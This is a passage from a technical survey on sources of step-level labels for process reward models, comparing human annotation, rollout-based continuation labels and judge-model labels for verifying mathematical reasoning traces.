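The annotators agree on 165 + 9 = 174 traces, so pₒ = 174/200 = 0.87. Each finds no error in 89% of traces and an error in 11%, so pₑ = 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.804. Then

κ = (0.87 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.34.

At least one annotator flags 35 of these traces, but only 9 of the 35 are flagged by both. Most of the reported errors therefore depend on one person's judgement.

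Uesato and colleagues measured 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.915 on their training data, where annotators had to find the first wrong step. Kappa is close to the raw percentage here because two people choosing at random among several steps would seldom pick the same one. The figure is slightly inflated because they had used the same data to remove annotators who disagreed too often. But they attribute most of the difference between the two kappas to the traces themselves. A solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, while errors in solutions with right answers tend to be subtler.

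Zheng and colleagues' figures show how difficulty affects agreement among experts. The table gives the share of ProcessBench solutions that needed three, four or five experts before three agreed. The last column is for solutions the experts judged correct.

| Collection | Wrong: first three agreed | Wrong: needed four | Wrong: needed five | Correct: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
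| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Agreement is lower for wrong solutions partly because all three experts have to choose the same step, whereas for a correct solution they only have to find no error. Solutions to harder problems also tend to be longer, which gives experts more steps to choose from. But agreement on correct solutions also falls with difficulty, so longer solutions and differences over the exact location of the error can't fully explain the disagreement.

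The table also omits the 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. Across the whole benchmark, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, but only about 46% if the discarded ones are included. Sun and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of *LSR-Ben* solutions, depending on the subject, but these figures appear to describe the labels after discussion, so they aren't comparable.

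### What difficulty does to the cost

*Hard2Verify* used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. Some solutions took up to four hours. The total was about 510 hours for the 200 solutions, or 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. At this rate, labelling as many steps as PRM800K contains would take about 220,000 hours, or 110 years of full-time work for one person.

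People qualified to judge research mathematics are even scarcer. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. They recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. Two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. They chose among four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject.

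Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the editors told them to treat an error as minor if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. Other projects could use the same test to separate recoverable errors from fatal ones.

These verdicts do not translate directly into step labels. One referee called a proof essentially flawless even though its summary of its own strategy was "at worst simply a false description of what's going on". The referee did not count this against the proof, because the argument never relied on the summary. Under local validity, the summary would be a false step, even though the proof received the best possible verdict.

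Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned the referee reports into labels that give the location of each error and the reason it is wrong. They left out one system, whose proofs had many errors each, and kept only proofs that every referee had marked for major revisions or every referee had called essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. GPT-5.5 then read the reports, merged duplicate complaints, and matched each error to an exact passage in the proof, which produced a list of 24 errors. Barkallah and colleagues say the benchmark is small because such labels are hard to obtain.

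They treat any other error a verifier reports in these proofs as a false alarm. This assumes the referees wrote down every error, but a referee who has found a serious gap has little reason to list smaller ones. Keeping only unanimous verdicts also removes the proofs that were hardest to judge. The 24 errors are good examples of wrong passages, but the remaining passages are less reliable examples of correct ones.

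The organisers of First Proof have since tried to discourage systems from wasting referees' time. In the third batch, released in October 2026, two or three referees scored each submission for correctness from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system that declined a problem scored zero, so a bad proof could score worse than no proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes this as including the burden of reading an incorrect proof in the evaluation.

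Researchers can save expert time by checking only some of the material, but the rest then has weaker labels. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, two experts reviewed every error that the judge model had reported and confirmed 26. They also reviewed a random sample of 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classed as sound but different from the human proof. Even if all 18 were correct, the error rate among the 371 could still be as high as about 15%, at the 95% confidence level.

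Reviewers may also check different things in the same collection. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes reviews of every chapter in a set of AI-written proofs. Some reviewers worked through individual lemmas and constants, while others concentrated on the overall structure, the exposition or the cited literature. If a reviewer who concentrated on structure reports no error, individual steps may still be wrong, so a dataset should record what each reviewer checked.

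### When human labels are worth the price

Human labels are most valuable in small test sets, where researchers can use a few hundred well-checked solutions to test a cheaper source of labels. They are also useful for written proofs, where outcome labels don't help. They are a poor choice for arithmetic, which a program can check exactly, and for projects that need hundreds of thousands of labels on olympiad-level proofs.

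Human labels are weakest on hard material. Discarding solutions that annotators disagree about makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it probably also removes the solutions with the subtlest errors. A verifier's score on the remaining solutions may therefore overstate its performance on hard cases. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing the disputed solutions separately, with every annotator's label and reason.

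Agreement does not guarantee correctness either. In fewer than 1% of cases, Zheng and colleagues' experts agreed that a solution was correct even though its final answer was wrong. Unless the reference answer was mistaken, they had all missed an error. Most of these cases were olympiad problems. The researchers could identify and discard them because the final answers were wrong, but they could not use this check to find errors the experts missed in solutions with correct final answers.

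The danger is greatest when the model knows the subject better than the annotator, who may accept a gap that sounds expert or reject a valid argument that is unfamiliar. The First Proof referees found that AI solutions often covered routine parts in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. The solutions sometimes appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A non-specialist could check all the routine parts and still miss an error.

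Annotators can use AI models for help, as *Hard2Verify*'s did, but this makes the labels less independent of the models that researchers later test on them. Requiring annotators to give reasons that other people can check is a safer form of help. For example, one First Proof submission, on a problem in probability, relied on a false lemma, and the referees' reports included an explicit counterexample to it. Even when finding a counterexample takes a specialist, many more people can verify it.

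## Labels from sampled continuations

When researchers know the final answer to a problem, they can label each step by estimating its continuation value, the chance that a model reaches the right answer from that point. Nobody has to read the steps, and researchers have produced millions of labels this way. However, continuation value can be high after a false step and low after a true one.

### From rollouts to labels

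Each sampled continuation is a *rollout*. To label step t, researchers

1. give a model the prefix at step t,
2. have it write K rollouts, each of which ends in a final answer,
3. compare each answer with the known right answer y*, and
4. count the successes, c.

The fraction of successes estimates the continuation value vₜ:

v̂ₜ = c / K

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this count to define two kinds of label. The *soft label* is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and the *hard label* is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose eight rollouts start from step 3 of the running example, which falsely claims "I have counted no number twice". If two correct the mistake and end in 98 while the other six end in 113, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

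*Math-Shepherd* used a 7-billion-parameter model to write eight rollouts per step, and labelled about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. The researchers also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the method. Hard labels based on four rollouts from a larger model matched the hand labels 86% of the time, compared with 75% for a simpler rule that looked for each step's number in a reference solution. Using more than four rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because more false steps had a rollout that reached the correct answer by luck.

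### Finding the first error by bisection

Labelling every step of an M-step solution takes K × M rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that looks only for the first error. It starts with a solution that has a wrong answer and samples rollouts from the middle. If any succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It then repeats the test on the remaining half until one step is left.

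In one illustration, a quarter of the rollouts from step 4 succeed, so the search moves to later steps. Half of those from step 6 succeed, so it moves later again. None succeeds from step 7, so the algorithm correctly labels step 7 as the first error. A 16-step solution needs four such tests, or 32 rollouts with K = 8, instead of the 128 needed to test every step.

The search assumes that a prefix without an error always produces at least one success and that a prefix with an error never does. If either assumption fails, the search can enter the wrong half, and it does not backtrack. Suppose only the last of 16 steps is wrong, and each correct prefix has a 10% success rate. To find the error, the search needs at least one successful rollout from each of steps 8, 12, 14 and 15. With eight rollouts per step, the chance of this is 57% at each step, so the search finds the error only about 11%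 of the time. Success rates usually rise as a solution nears its end, which would improve these odds. The second assumption fails if the model often corrects its own errors, because rollouts from after an error then succeed and the search moves past it.

OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones for further errors. It prioritizes wrong answers that start from prefixes with a high success rate, much as Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers for their labellers. Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step separately on the same computing budget. Their steps are stretches of text about a sixteenth as long as an average solution, so a step can begin or end mid-sentence. Such steps may be acceptable for training a verifier, but they are unsuitable for labelling individual statements as true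 or false.

### How often hard labels are wrong

If each rollout from a prefix succeeds independently with probability v, the chance that the hard label is 1 is

Pr(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − v)ᴷ,

a formula that *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses to analyse label noise. Take K = 8 and a correct step on a hard problem, from which the model succeeds 10% of the time. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the correct step has a 43% chance of the label "wrong". Now take a false step that the model repairs 5% of the time. At least one rollout succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34, so the false step has a 34% chance of the label "right".

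The table gives the chance of the label "right" for other success rates and numbers of rollouts.

| Success rate from the prefix | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

Extra rollouts make labels more accurate for correct steps on hard problems but less accurate for false steps that the model can repair. With 32 rollouts, the false step that the model repairs 5% of the time has an 81% chance of being labeled "right". With eight rollouts, step 3 of the running example has a 34% chance of getting that label if the model corrects the double counting 5% of the time. The chance is 99.6% if the model corrects it half the time, which is more realistic for a current model on such an easy problem.

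Success rates as low as 10% are common on hard problems. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 100 research-level mathematics questions 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of the questions at least once, but it solved 19 of those in three or fewer of the 20 attempts.

A guessable answer causes the opposite problem. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random is right half the time, so nearly every step would get the hard label 1. Stump and colleagues asked contributors for "unguessable" answers, but several questions had only a few possible answers.

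*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* argues that positive labels based on few successful continuations are the noisiest. A false step that the model repairs 5% of the time has a 28% chance of exactly one success in eight continuations, whereas a true step with a 50% success rate has only a 3% chance. Four successes would almost rule out that false step, but not one that the model repairs half the time, because its success rate is the same as the true step's.

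Soft labels keep this information but are imprecise. When the true success rate is 50%, a fraction based on eight rollouts is typically off by about 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore warns against training a verifier to reproduce the fraction as if it were exact. It recommends treating the result as a count of successes in a known number of trials.

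### Prospects and validity

More rollouts give a better estimate of one model's chance of success, but whether a step is valid doesn't depend on which model continues it. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a verifier trained on rollout labels learns to predict whether the model that wrote the rollouts will reach the answer.

A stronger model fails less often after correct steps but may also repair more false ones, so its labels are not always better. *Math-Shepherd* found that larger models gave more accurate labels on GSM8K, but that labels were much worse when the model had not seen the problems in training. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* tested newer models on harder problems. Seven models wrote rollouts for solutions from PRM800K, and the resulting hard labels matched the human ones only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. A general model with 32 billion parameters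 reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Self-correction may explain part of the difference between the two studies, because models seldom revised their work in 2023. The human labels are also an imperfect test of validity, since a negative label in PRM800K does not always mean that the step is false.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that verifiers learn both kinds of mistake. They trained a verifier on hard labels from eight rollouts per step and tested it on ProcessBench. It accepted 90.2% of the fully correct solutions to GSM8K problems, but only 65.8% on MATH, 28.0% on OlympiadBench and 41.9% on Omni-MATH. A verifier trained on PRM800K accepted at least 86% on all four. One would expect this pattern if many correct steps on hard problems had been labelled wrong.

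The same researchers trained a verifier on the Math-Shepherd labels and tested it on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a false step. It located 3.8% of the errors on average, while the verifier trained on PRM800K located 38.2%. Rollout labels are particularly weak on such solutions because a model has already reached the right answer from every prefix of the trace, so further rollouts from those prefixes are likely to succeed too. The running example is one such trace.

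Whether step scores measure prospects or validity also affects how to score a whole solution. If each score were the probability that the step is correct, it would make sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better for verifiers trained on rollout labels. Each score from such a verifier estimates the chance of eventual success, and the last one takes the whole solution into account. For verifiers trained on labels from people or a judge model, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better than using the last score.

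One way to avoid confusing the two properties is to label both. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025), each step has a correctness label from a judge model and a second label for the fraction of rollouts that succeed. Step 3 could then be labeled incorrect even if a high fraction of its rollouts succeed.

### Thresholds and soft labels

Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule was to label a step wrong only if every rollout failed, even though a single lucky rollout can then turn a false step into a positive example. They used 3 million training samples with eight rollouts per step, and tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 for the share of successful rollouts. As the threshold rose, the trained verifiers became worse both at finding errors and at choosing the best of eight solutions.

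A stricter rule accepts fewer false steps but also rejects more correct ones. Suppose a step in the earlier examples needs at least two successes out of eight. The false step with a 5% repair rate then gets the label "right" 6% of the time, down from 34%, and the correct step with a 10% success rate gets it 19% of the time, down from 57%. A researcher who needs only a small, clean set of examples could discard steps with intermediate counts, but even eight successes out of eight do not show that a step is true.

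The evidence on hard and soft labels is mixed:

- The *Math-Shepherd* researchers found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on the two.
- Luo and colleagues found soft labels better. Their verifier classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones, on a small test set of their own.
- Zhang and colleagues found little difference on their 3 million samples. They then kept only solutions for which the rollouts and a judge model agreed on the location of the error. On the 1.5 million samples that remained, hard labels were clearly better.

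Zhang and colleagues think noise hid the difference before filtering. They argue that correctness is a yes-or-no property, so a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step only trains the verifier to reflect the problem's difficulty. This could also help explain the opposite result from Luo and colleagues, who excluded very easy and very hard problems but did not check the labels with a judge. In noisy data, the count helps separate well-supported positives from lucky ones, but once a judge has confirmed the labels, it mostly reflects difficulty. No one has tested this explanation directly.

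*From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which varies the number of rollouts instead of fixing it, also trains on soft labels. It argues that fractions near 0.5 represent uncertainty and rightly have less influence on training. But a fraction near 0.5 can also come from a plainly false step that the model corrects in about half of the rollouts.

Another option is to compare the success rates before and after a step. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* for models that write tests to expose bugs in programs. They labelled a step right if the success rate after it was at least 90% of the rate before it. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed after step 2 of the running example and two of eight after step 3. The ratio is one third, so step 3 is labelled wrong, although its hard label would be 1.

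This rule handles self-correction better, but it is very sensitive to chance when K is small. Suppose a correct step leaves the true success rate at 50%. With eight independent rollouts before the step and eight after, the second success count is lower than the first about 40% of the time, and any drop fails the 90% rule. Gan and colleagues reduced such errors by discarding every trace in which a judge model disagreed with any label.

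### Repairing the labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a judge model to find successful rollouts that explicitly correct the step being labelled, and counts them as failures for that step before computing the label. In the running example, a rollout from step 3 that says 15 appears twice and then reaches 98 would count as a failure for step 3. If every successful rollout makes such a correction, the step's hard label changes from 1 to 0. Rollouts from step 4 have nothing to correct, so step 4 keeps its correct label. The filter can miss a correction if the model writes 98 without mentioning the mistake.

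With a small judge model, this filter raised agreement with the human labels from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–69.3%, so about three in ten labels still disagreed.

The second stage uses the verifier to revise its own training labels. The researchers train it on the filtered labels and have it score every step again. If rₜ is the new score and yₜ the current label, then

new label = rₜ if |rₜ − yₜ| > δ, and yₜ otherwise.

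They retrain on the revised labels and repeat the process three times, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. They reason that most of the filtered labels are right, so a large disagreement more often means a bad label than a bad prediction. In one example, a model factorising 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The verifier trained on ordinary rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. Filtering the labels lowered the score to 42.6, and revising them lowered it to 35.8.

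On ProcessBench, the average score rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 after the revisions. On hard problems, however, the method seems to have repaired only one kind of error. On OlympiadBench, the verifier located 12.6% of the errors before the repairs and 35.8% after them, but the share of correct solutions it accepted rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. The revisions were mainly meant to relabel correct steps that had been marked wrong, and there is little sign that they did so on these problems. A verifier may be unable to correct such labels if it has learned the same mistake from thousands of other examples.

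### Replacing rollouts with probabilities

Rollouts are expensive because the model has to write out a full solution each time. A cheaper approach is to measure how much a step changes the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, also measure the change for wrong answers. If P is the problem, s the step, A the right answer and B₁, …, Bₘ are m wrong answers, the step's score is

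score(s) = [log p(A | P, s) − log p(A | P)] − the average over j of [log p(Bⱼ | P, s) − log p(Bⱼ | P)].

The first bracket measures how much the step raises the probability of the right answer, and the second does the same for a wrong answer. A good step should raise the first probability and lower the second. Suppose adding step 3 of the running example reduces the model's probability of 98 from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises its probability of 113 from 0.1 to 0.4. With 113 as the only wrong answer, the score is log 0.4 − log 4 ≈ −2.3. The step gets a low score even if the model would later have corrected itself.

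Lee and colleagues sample four wrong answers from the model. If the model keeps answering a problem correctly, they make wrong answers by changing a sign or an operation. They report that the method takes 84% less labelling time than eight rollouts per step and generates 98% fewer tokens. The time saving is the better guide to how much compute the method saves, because the model still has to process the text to calculate the probabilities. A verifier trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, against 38.8 for one trained on rollout labels.

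The scores are noisy for the first steps of a solution, when the model can't yet predict the answer well. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture that uses rollouts for the first step. This raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 and still cut the time by 70%.

*Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain* (Royer, Bhattacharjya et al., 2026) uses a related score for tasks that include writing code. Such tasks can have many acceptable answers, so the method compares the correct answer a step supports most with the incorrect answer it supports most. The computation required grows only linearly with the length of the trace.

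These scores avoid the worst effect of self-correction, but they still measure progress towards an answer. A true step that repeats earlier work scores near zero because it barely changes the probabilities. A false step can score well if it makes the right answer more likely, as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 does. The scores also depend on how likely the model already was to reach the right answer, so they can't replace checking whether a step is valid.

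### When the reference answer is missing or wrong

All these methods need some way to recognise a right answer, and a wrong reference can reverse the labels. Suppose the answer key for the running example lists 113 instead of 98. The share of rollouts that make the double-counting mistake and end in 113 is 20% after step 2, 50% after step 3, and zero after the correction in step 4. The correct key would give these steps soft labels of 0.8, 0.5 and 1. The faulty key gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0, so step 3, which is false, looks like an improvement, and the correction looks like an error.

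Even carefully prepared collections contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In June 2026, its maintainers released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The figure counts errors of any kind, so the share of problems with a wrong final answer may be lower.

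Stump and colleagues found errors in their own questions when they compared the reference answers with the models' work. After an initial review, they corrected four more reference answers, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In those three cases, rollouts that reached the right answer would have counted as failures. If most rollouts agree on an answer that differs from the reference, researchers should check the reference before using the labels.

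Luo et al. and Gan et al. both discarded problems that were too hard for their models. This probably also removes many problems with a wrong reference answer, since correct solutions never match that answer. But it leaves few labels for the hardest reasoning, where human labels are also scarcest.

A reference answer is not always necessary. Gan and colleagues had a program run each test the model wrote, and counted a success if the test exposed the bug and predicted the correct output. Computing that output still required a trusted solution. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need more changes for open-ended tasks. Every completed rollout of a proof ends with the same statement, so every step would get the label "right".

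## Labels from models acting as judges

A judge model reads a trace and labels its steps directly. It doesn't need a known final answer, so it can label proofs, and it costs far less than an expert. But its labels are themselves model outputs, so researchers have to measure how often they are wrong and whether the judge more often accepts incorrect steps or rejects correct ones.

### Setting up a judge

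A typical prompt contains the problem, the numbered steps and the label format. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tell the judge to reason about every step, then write "correct" or "incorrect" for each one and for the proof as a whole. The prompt also has to state the labelling convention, which for them is that every step after the first error counts as wrong.

Researchers can ask for a label on every step or only for the first error. *Hard2Verify* compared the two prompts on 23 models, using a score that combines two success rates. If a is the share of correct cases that the judge gets right and b the share of faulty ones, then

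F = 2ab / (a + b).

The ProcessBench scores in this and earlier sections use the same formula. A judge that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so F = 0.

Asking the judge to label every step, then taking the first step labelled as an error, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the open model Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6. Overall, twelve models improved and eleven got worse. The researchers suspect that labelling every step makes the model inspect the steps more closely, which helps only if it can judge individual steps well. They recommend trying both prompts on each judge.

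### Giving the judge a reference or a program

If a reference solution exists, the judge can compare the trace with it. In *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, a model does this in a single reply. For each step, the model identifies the relevant parts of the problem, the reference and the rest of the trace, explains its verdict, and gives a label. One step may correspond to several lines of the reference. In the running example, a reference with the line "15 is in both lists, so subtract it once" would show the judge the error in step 3.

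With a small judge, Llama-3 8B, the labels matched human ones 87.5% of the time on GSM8K and 76.2% on MATH. Rollout labels were about as accurate (87.3% and 76.4%) but took more than twice as many tokens to produce. These figures come from only 30 and 56 solutions, respectively. The two methods made different mistakes: among steps that corresponded to a single line of the reference, the judge accepted 84% of the correct ones and caught 70% of the wrong ones, while rollouts accepted 67% and caught 85%.

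Verifiers trained on the judge's labels were poor at finding errors. On OlympiadBench, the better of the two verifiers accepted 85.0% of correct solutions but located only 11.1% of the errors. The judge was weak and the training set was small, so these results don't rule out the approach. A more basic limit is that Rizvi and colleagues assume a clean reference solution, which new research problems don't have.

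A judge can also run code. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a verifier to analyse each step in words and then write a Python program to check it. The verifier receives the program's output before it gives a verdict. For step 3 of the running example, the program could add up the qualifying integers and return 98.

Most of the benefit came from the written analysis. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that answered "yes" or "no" immediately scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. When the verifier wrote an analysis first, and the researchers averaged eight attempts, it scored 79.3. Adding code raised this to 79.9, and running the code raised it to 80.5. Code can check a calculation, but it can't easily check whether a proof has covered every case.

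### Judge, rollout and human labels compared

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues trained one verifier on rollout labels and another on labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using the same 860,000 samples. They trained a third on about 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K. The table gives each verifier's ProcessBench scores and, in the last column, its accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions.

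| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels detected errors best, with less than a third as much data. Those labels covered only MATH problems, but the verifier was also best on the two olympiad collections. Rollout labels gave the best results only on GSM8K, where a model can usually finish a correct solution.

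The judge-trained verifier was too lenient. It accepted 95% to 99% of the correct solutions in each collection, but located only 22% to 44% of the errors. The rollout-trained verifier was too strict on hard problems, where it rejected more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions.

The order reverses in the last column. Choosing the best of eight counts a right final answer as correct even if the working is flawed, so it is a poor test of step labels. The differences are also small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three verifiers.

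The comparison between rollouts and the judge is more reliable than the comparison with human labels, because only the labels differ. The human labels are for different solutions, written by another model, so some of their advantage may come from the solutions themselves. The judge dates from 2024, and a current one would probably give better labels.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so agreement between them is better evidence than either alone. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods placed the error at the same step, a procedure they call *consensus filtering*. About 40% of the 860,000 samples met this condition. A verifier trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

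The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed but did not improve on the judge. It also didn't reduce labelling work, since both methods had to label everything first. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter filter that discarded a solution if any of its labels differed. This removed about 51% of their candidates and left 23,000 examples.

Filtered labels can still produce strong verifiers. Zhang's team released a 7-billion-parameter verifier whose training data had gone through a consensus filter. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5.

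However, the filter discards some kinds of solutions more often than others. Rollouts usually miss false steps in solutions with right answers, so when a good judge catches such a step, the filter discards the solution. These solutions are valuable for training probes. The filter also removes correct solutions to hard problems when every rollout from some step fails.

### Using a judge's probabilities

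Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a verifier without step labels or known answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability that a general model assigns to each sign. If pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are these probabilities after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻.

The score for "no error" is the sum of log pₜ⁺ over all steps. Suppose the model's probabilities for the plus sign after the four steps of the running example are 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. A first error at step 3 has probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.60, and no error has probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15. The best guess is therefore that the first error is at step 3.

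The researchers put several traces into one long input, each with a proposed set of signs, instead of using these guesses directly. The earlier traces act as examples for the later ones. The researchers train the verifier to propose error positions that make the whole collection score highly. Because the score can also become very high when every trace has the same proposed position, whatever the traces contain, they added a correction.

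Scoring each trace separately with the same base model gave ProcessBench scores of 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6, from the easiest collection to the hardest. The trained verifier scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8. Training gets more out of the model than a single judgement does, but the training signal still comes from the model's own judgements. If the model regularly accepts a certain kind of invalid step, nothing in the procedure corrects that error.

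### Why weak judges accept nearly everything

*Hard2Verify* contains competition solutions whose steps were labelled by experts. These solutions were much harder to judge than those in ProcessBench. The table shows some of the *Hard2Verify* results from 2025. The first two score columns give F scores, and the last gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge or verifier | Every step (F) | First error (F) | Whole solution (balanced accuracy) |
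|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 | 57.0 |

The weaker judges failed by accepting almost every step. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2 and an F of 24.7 on single steps, which implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Ordinary accuracy would hide this, because 58% of the steps are correct and a judge that accepted everything would score 58%.

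Many of the missed errors were omissions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both solutions. A judge that only looks for false sentences will miss such gaps.

Models that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher as judges, so a judge may need some of that ability to spot errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught more of the errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models. A judge that does well on an older model's traces may therefore do worse on a newer one's.

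*Hard2Verify* expresses optimism that checking is easier than solving. On most problems, a model labelled a larger share of the steps in its own solution correctly than it had written correctly. But a judge that accepts every step labels exactly the correct steps correctly, which makes the two shares equal, so the result shows only that the models judged better than they would have by accepting everything.

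### Longer reasoning, votes and discussion

Letting a judge reason for longer reduced the problem. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its step score on *Hard2Verify* from 61.5 to 74.6, and the same change raised the smaller gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 short judgements from gpt-oss-20B gave no meaningful improvement. *Hard2Verify* suggests that a judge has to work through the steps in order, so combining several short judgements can't replace a longer one.

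Simple probability offers another explanation. Suppose three judges each have a 40% chance of catching an error, independently of one another. At least two of them catch it with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35,

so the vote does worse than one judge. If each has an 80% chance, the vote catches 90%. Voting strengthens whatever a judge usually does, including missing errors. This may be why it helped Zhao and colleagues, whose verifier reasoned about each step and was already fairly accurate. Averaging eight of its checks raised its ProcessBench score from 75.2 to 80.5.

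Flagging a step if any judge objects would catch 78% of errors in the first case, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, the three together flag about 14%.

Wang and colleagues tried to pool judges' findings with fewer false alarms. In their system, each judge first lists defects independently. Then either one model reads the trace and merges the lists, or the judges debate them under a moderator that is given the discussion but not the trace. On *Hard2Verify*, three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3 after a debate and 80.3 after a merge, while the best single copy scored about 69. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 on its own. The debate used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus but cost \$12.35 for the 200 solutions, compared with \$79.13 for Opus, because the open model is much cheaper per token.

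Majority voting did 9 to 26 points worse than debate across the panels, because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same step. Combining all the judges' lists achieved most of debate's gain over majority voting, and beat debate in two of six panels. Debate may not be worth the extra effort if only step labels are needed, though it does produce a single list without duplicates, which is easier for a person to check.

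### Checking whether a reported flaw exists

Strong judges can also be too strict. Kong and colleagues found that this was nearly always the reason when GPT-5.5 rejected university-level proofs that experts had approved. A judge rewarded in training only for the right overall verdict may also reject a flawed proof for a flaw that isn't there. The verdict is then correct, but a step label based on the judge's explanation marks the wrong step.

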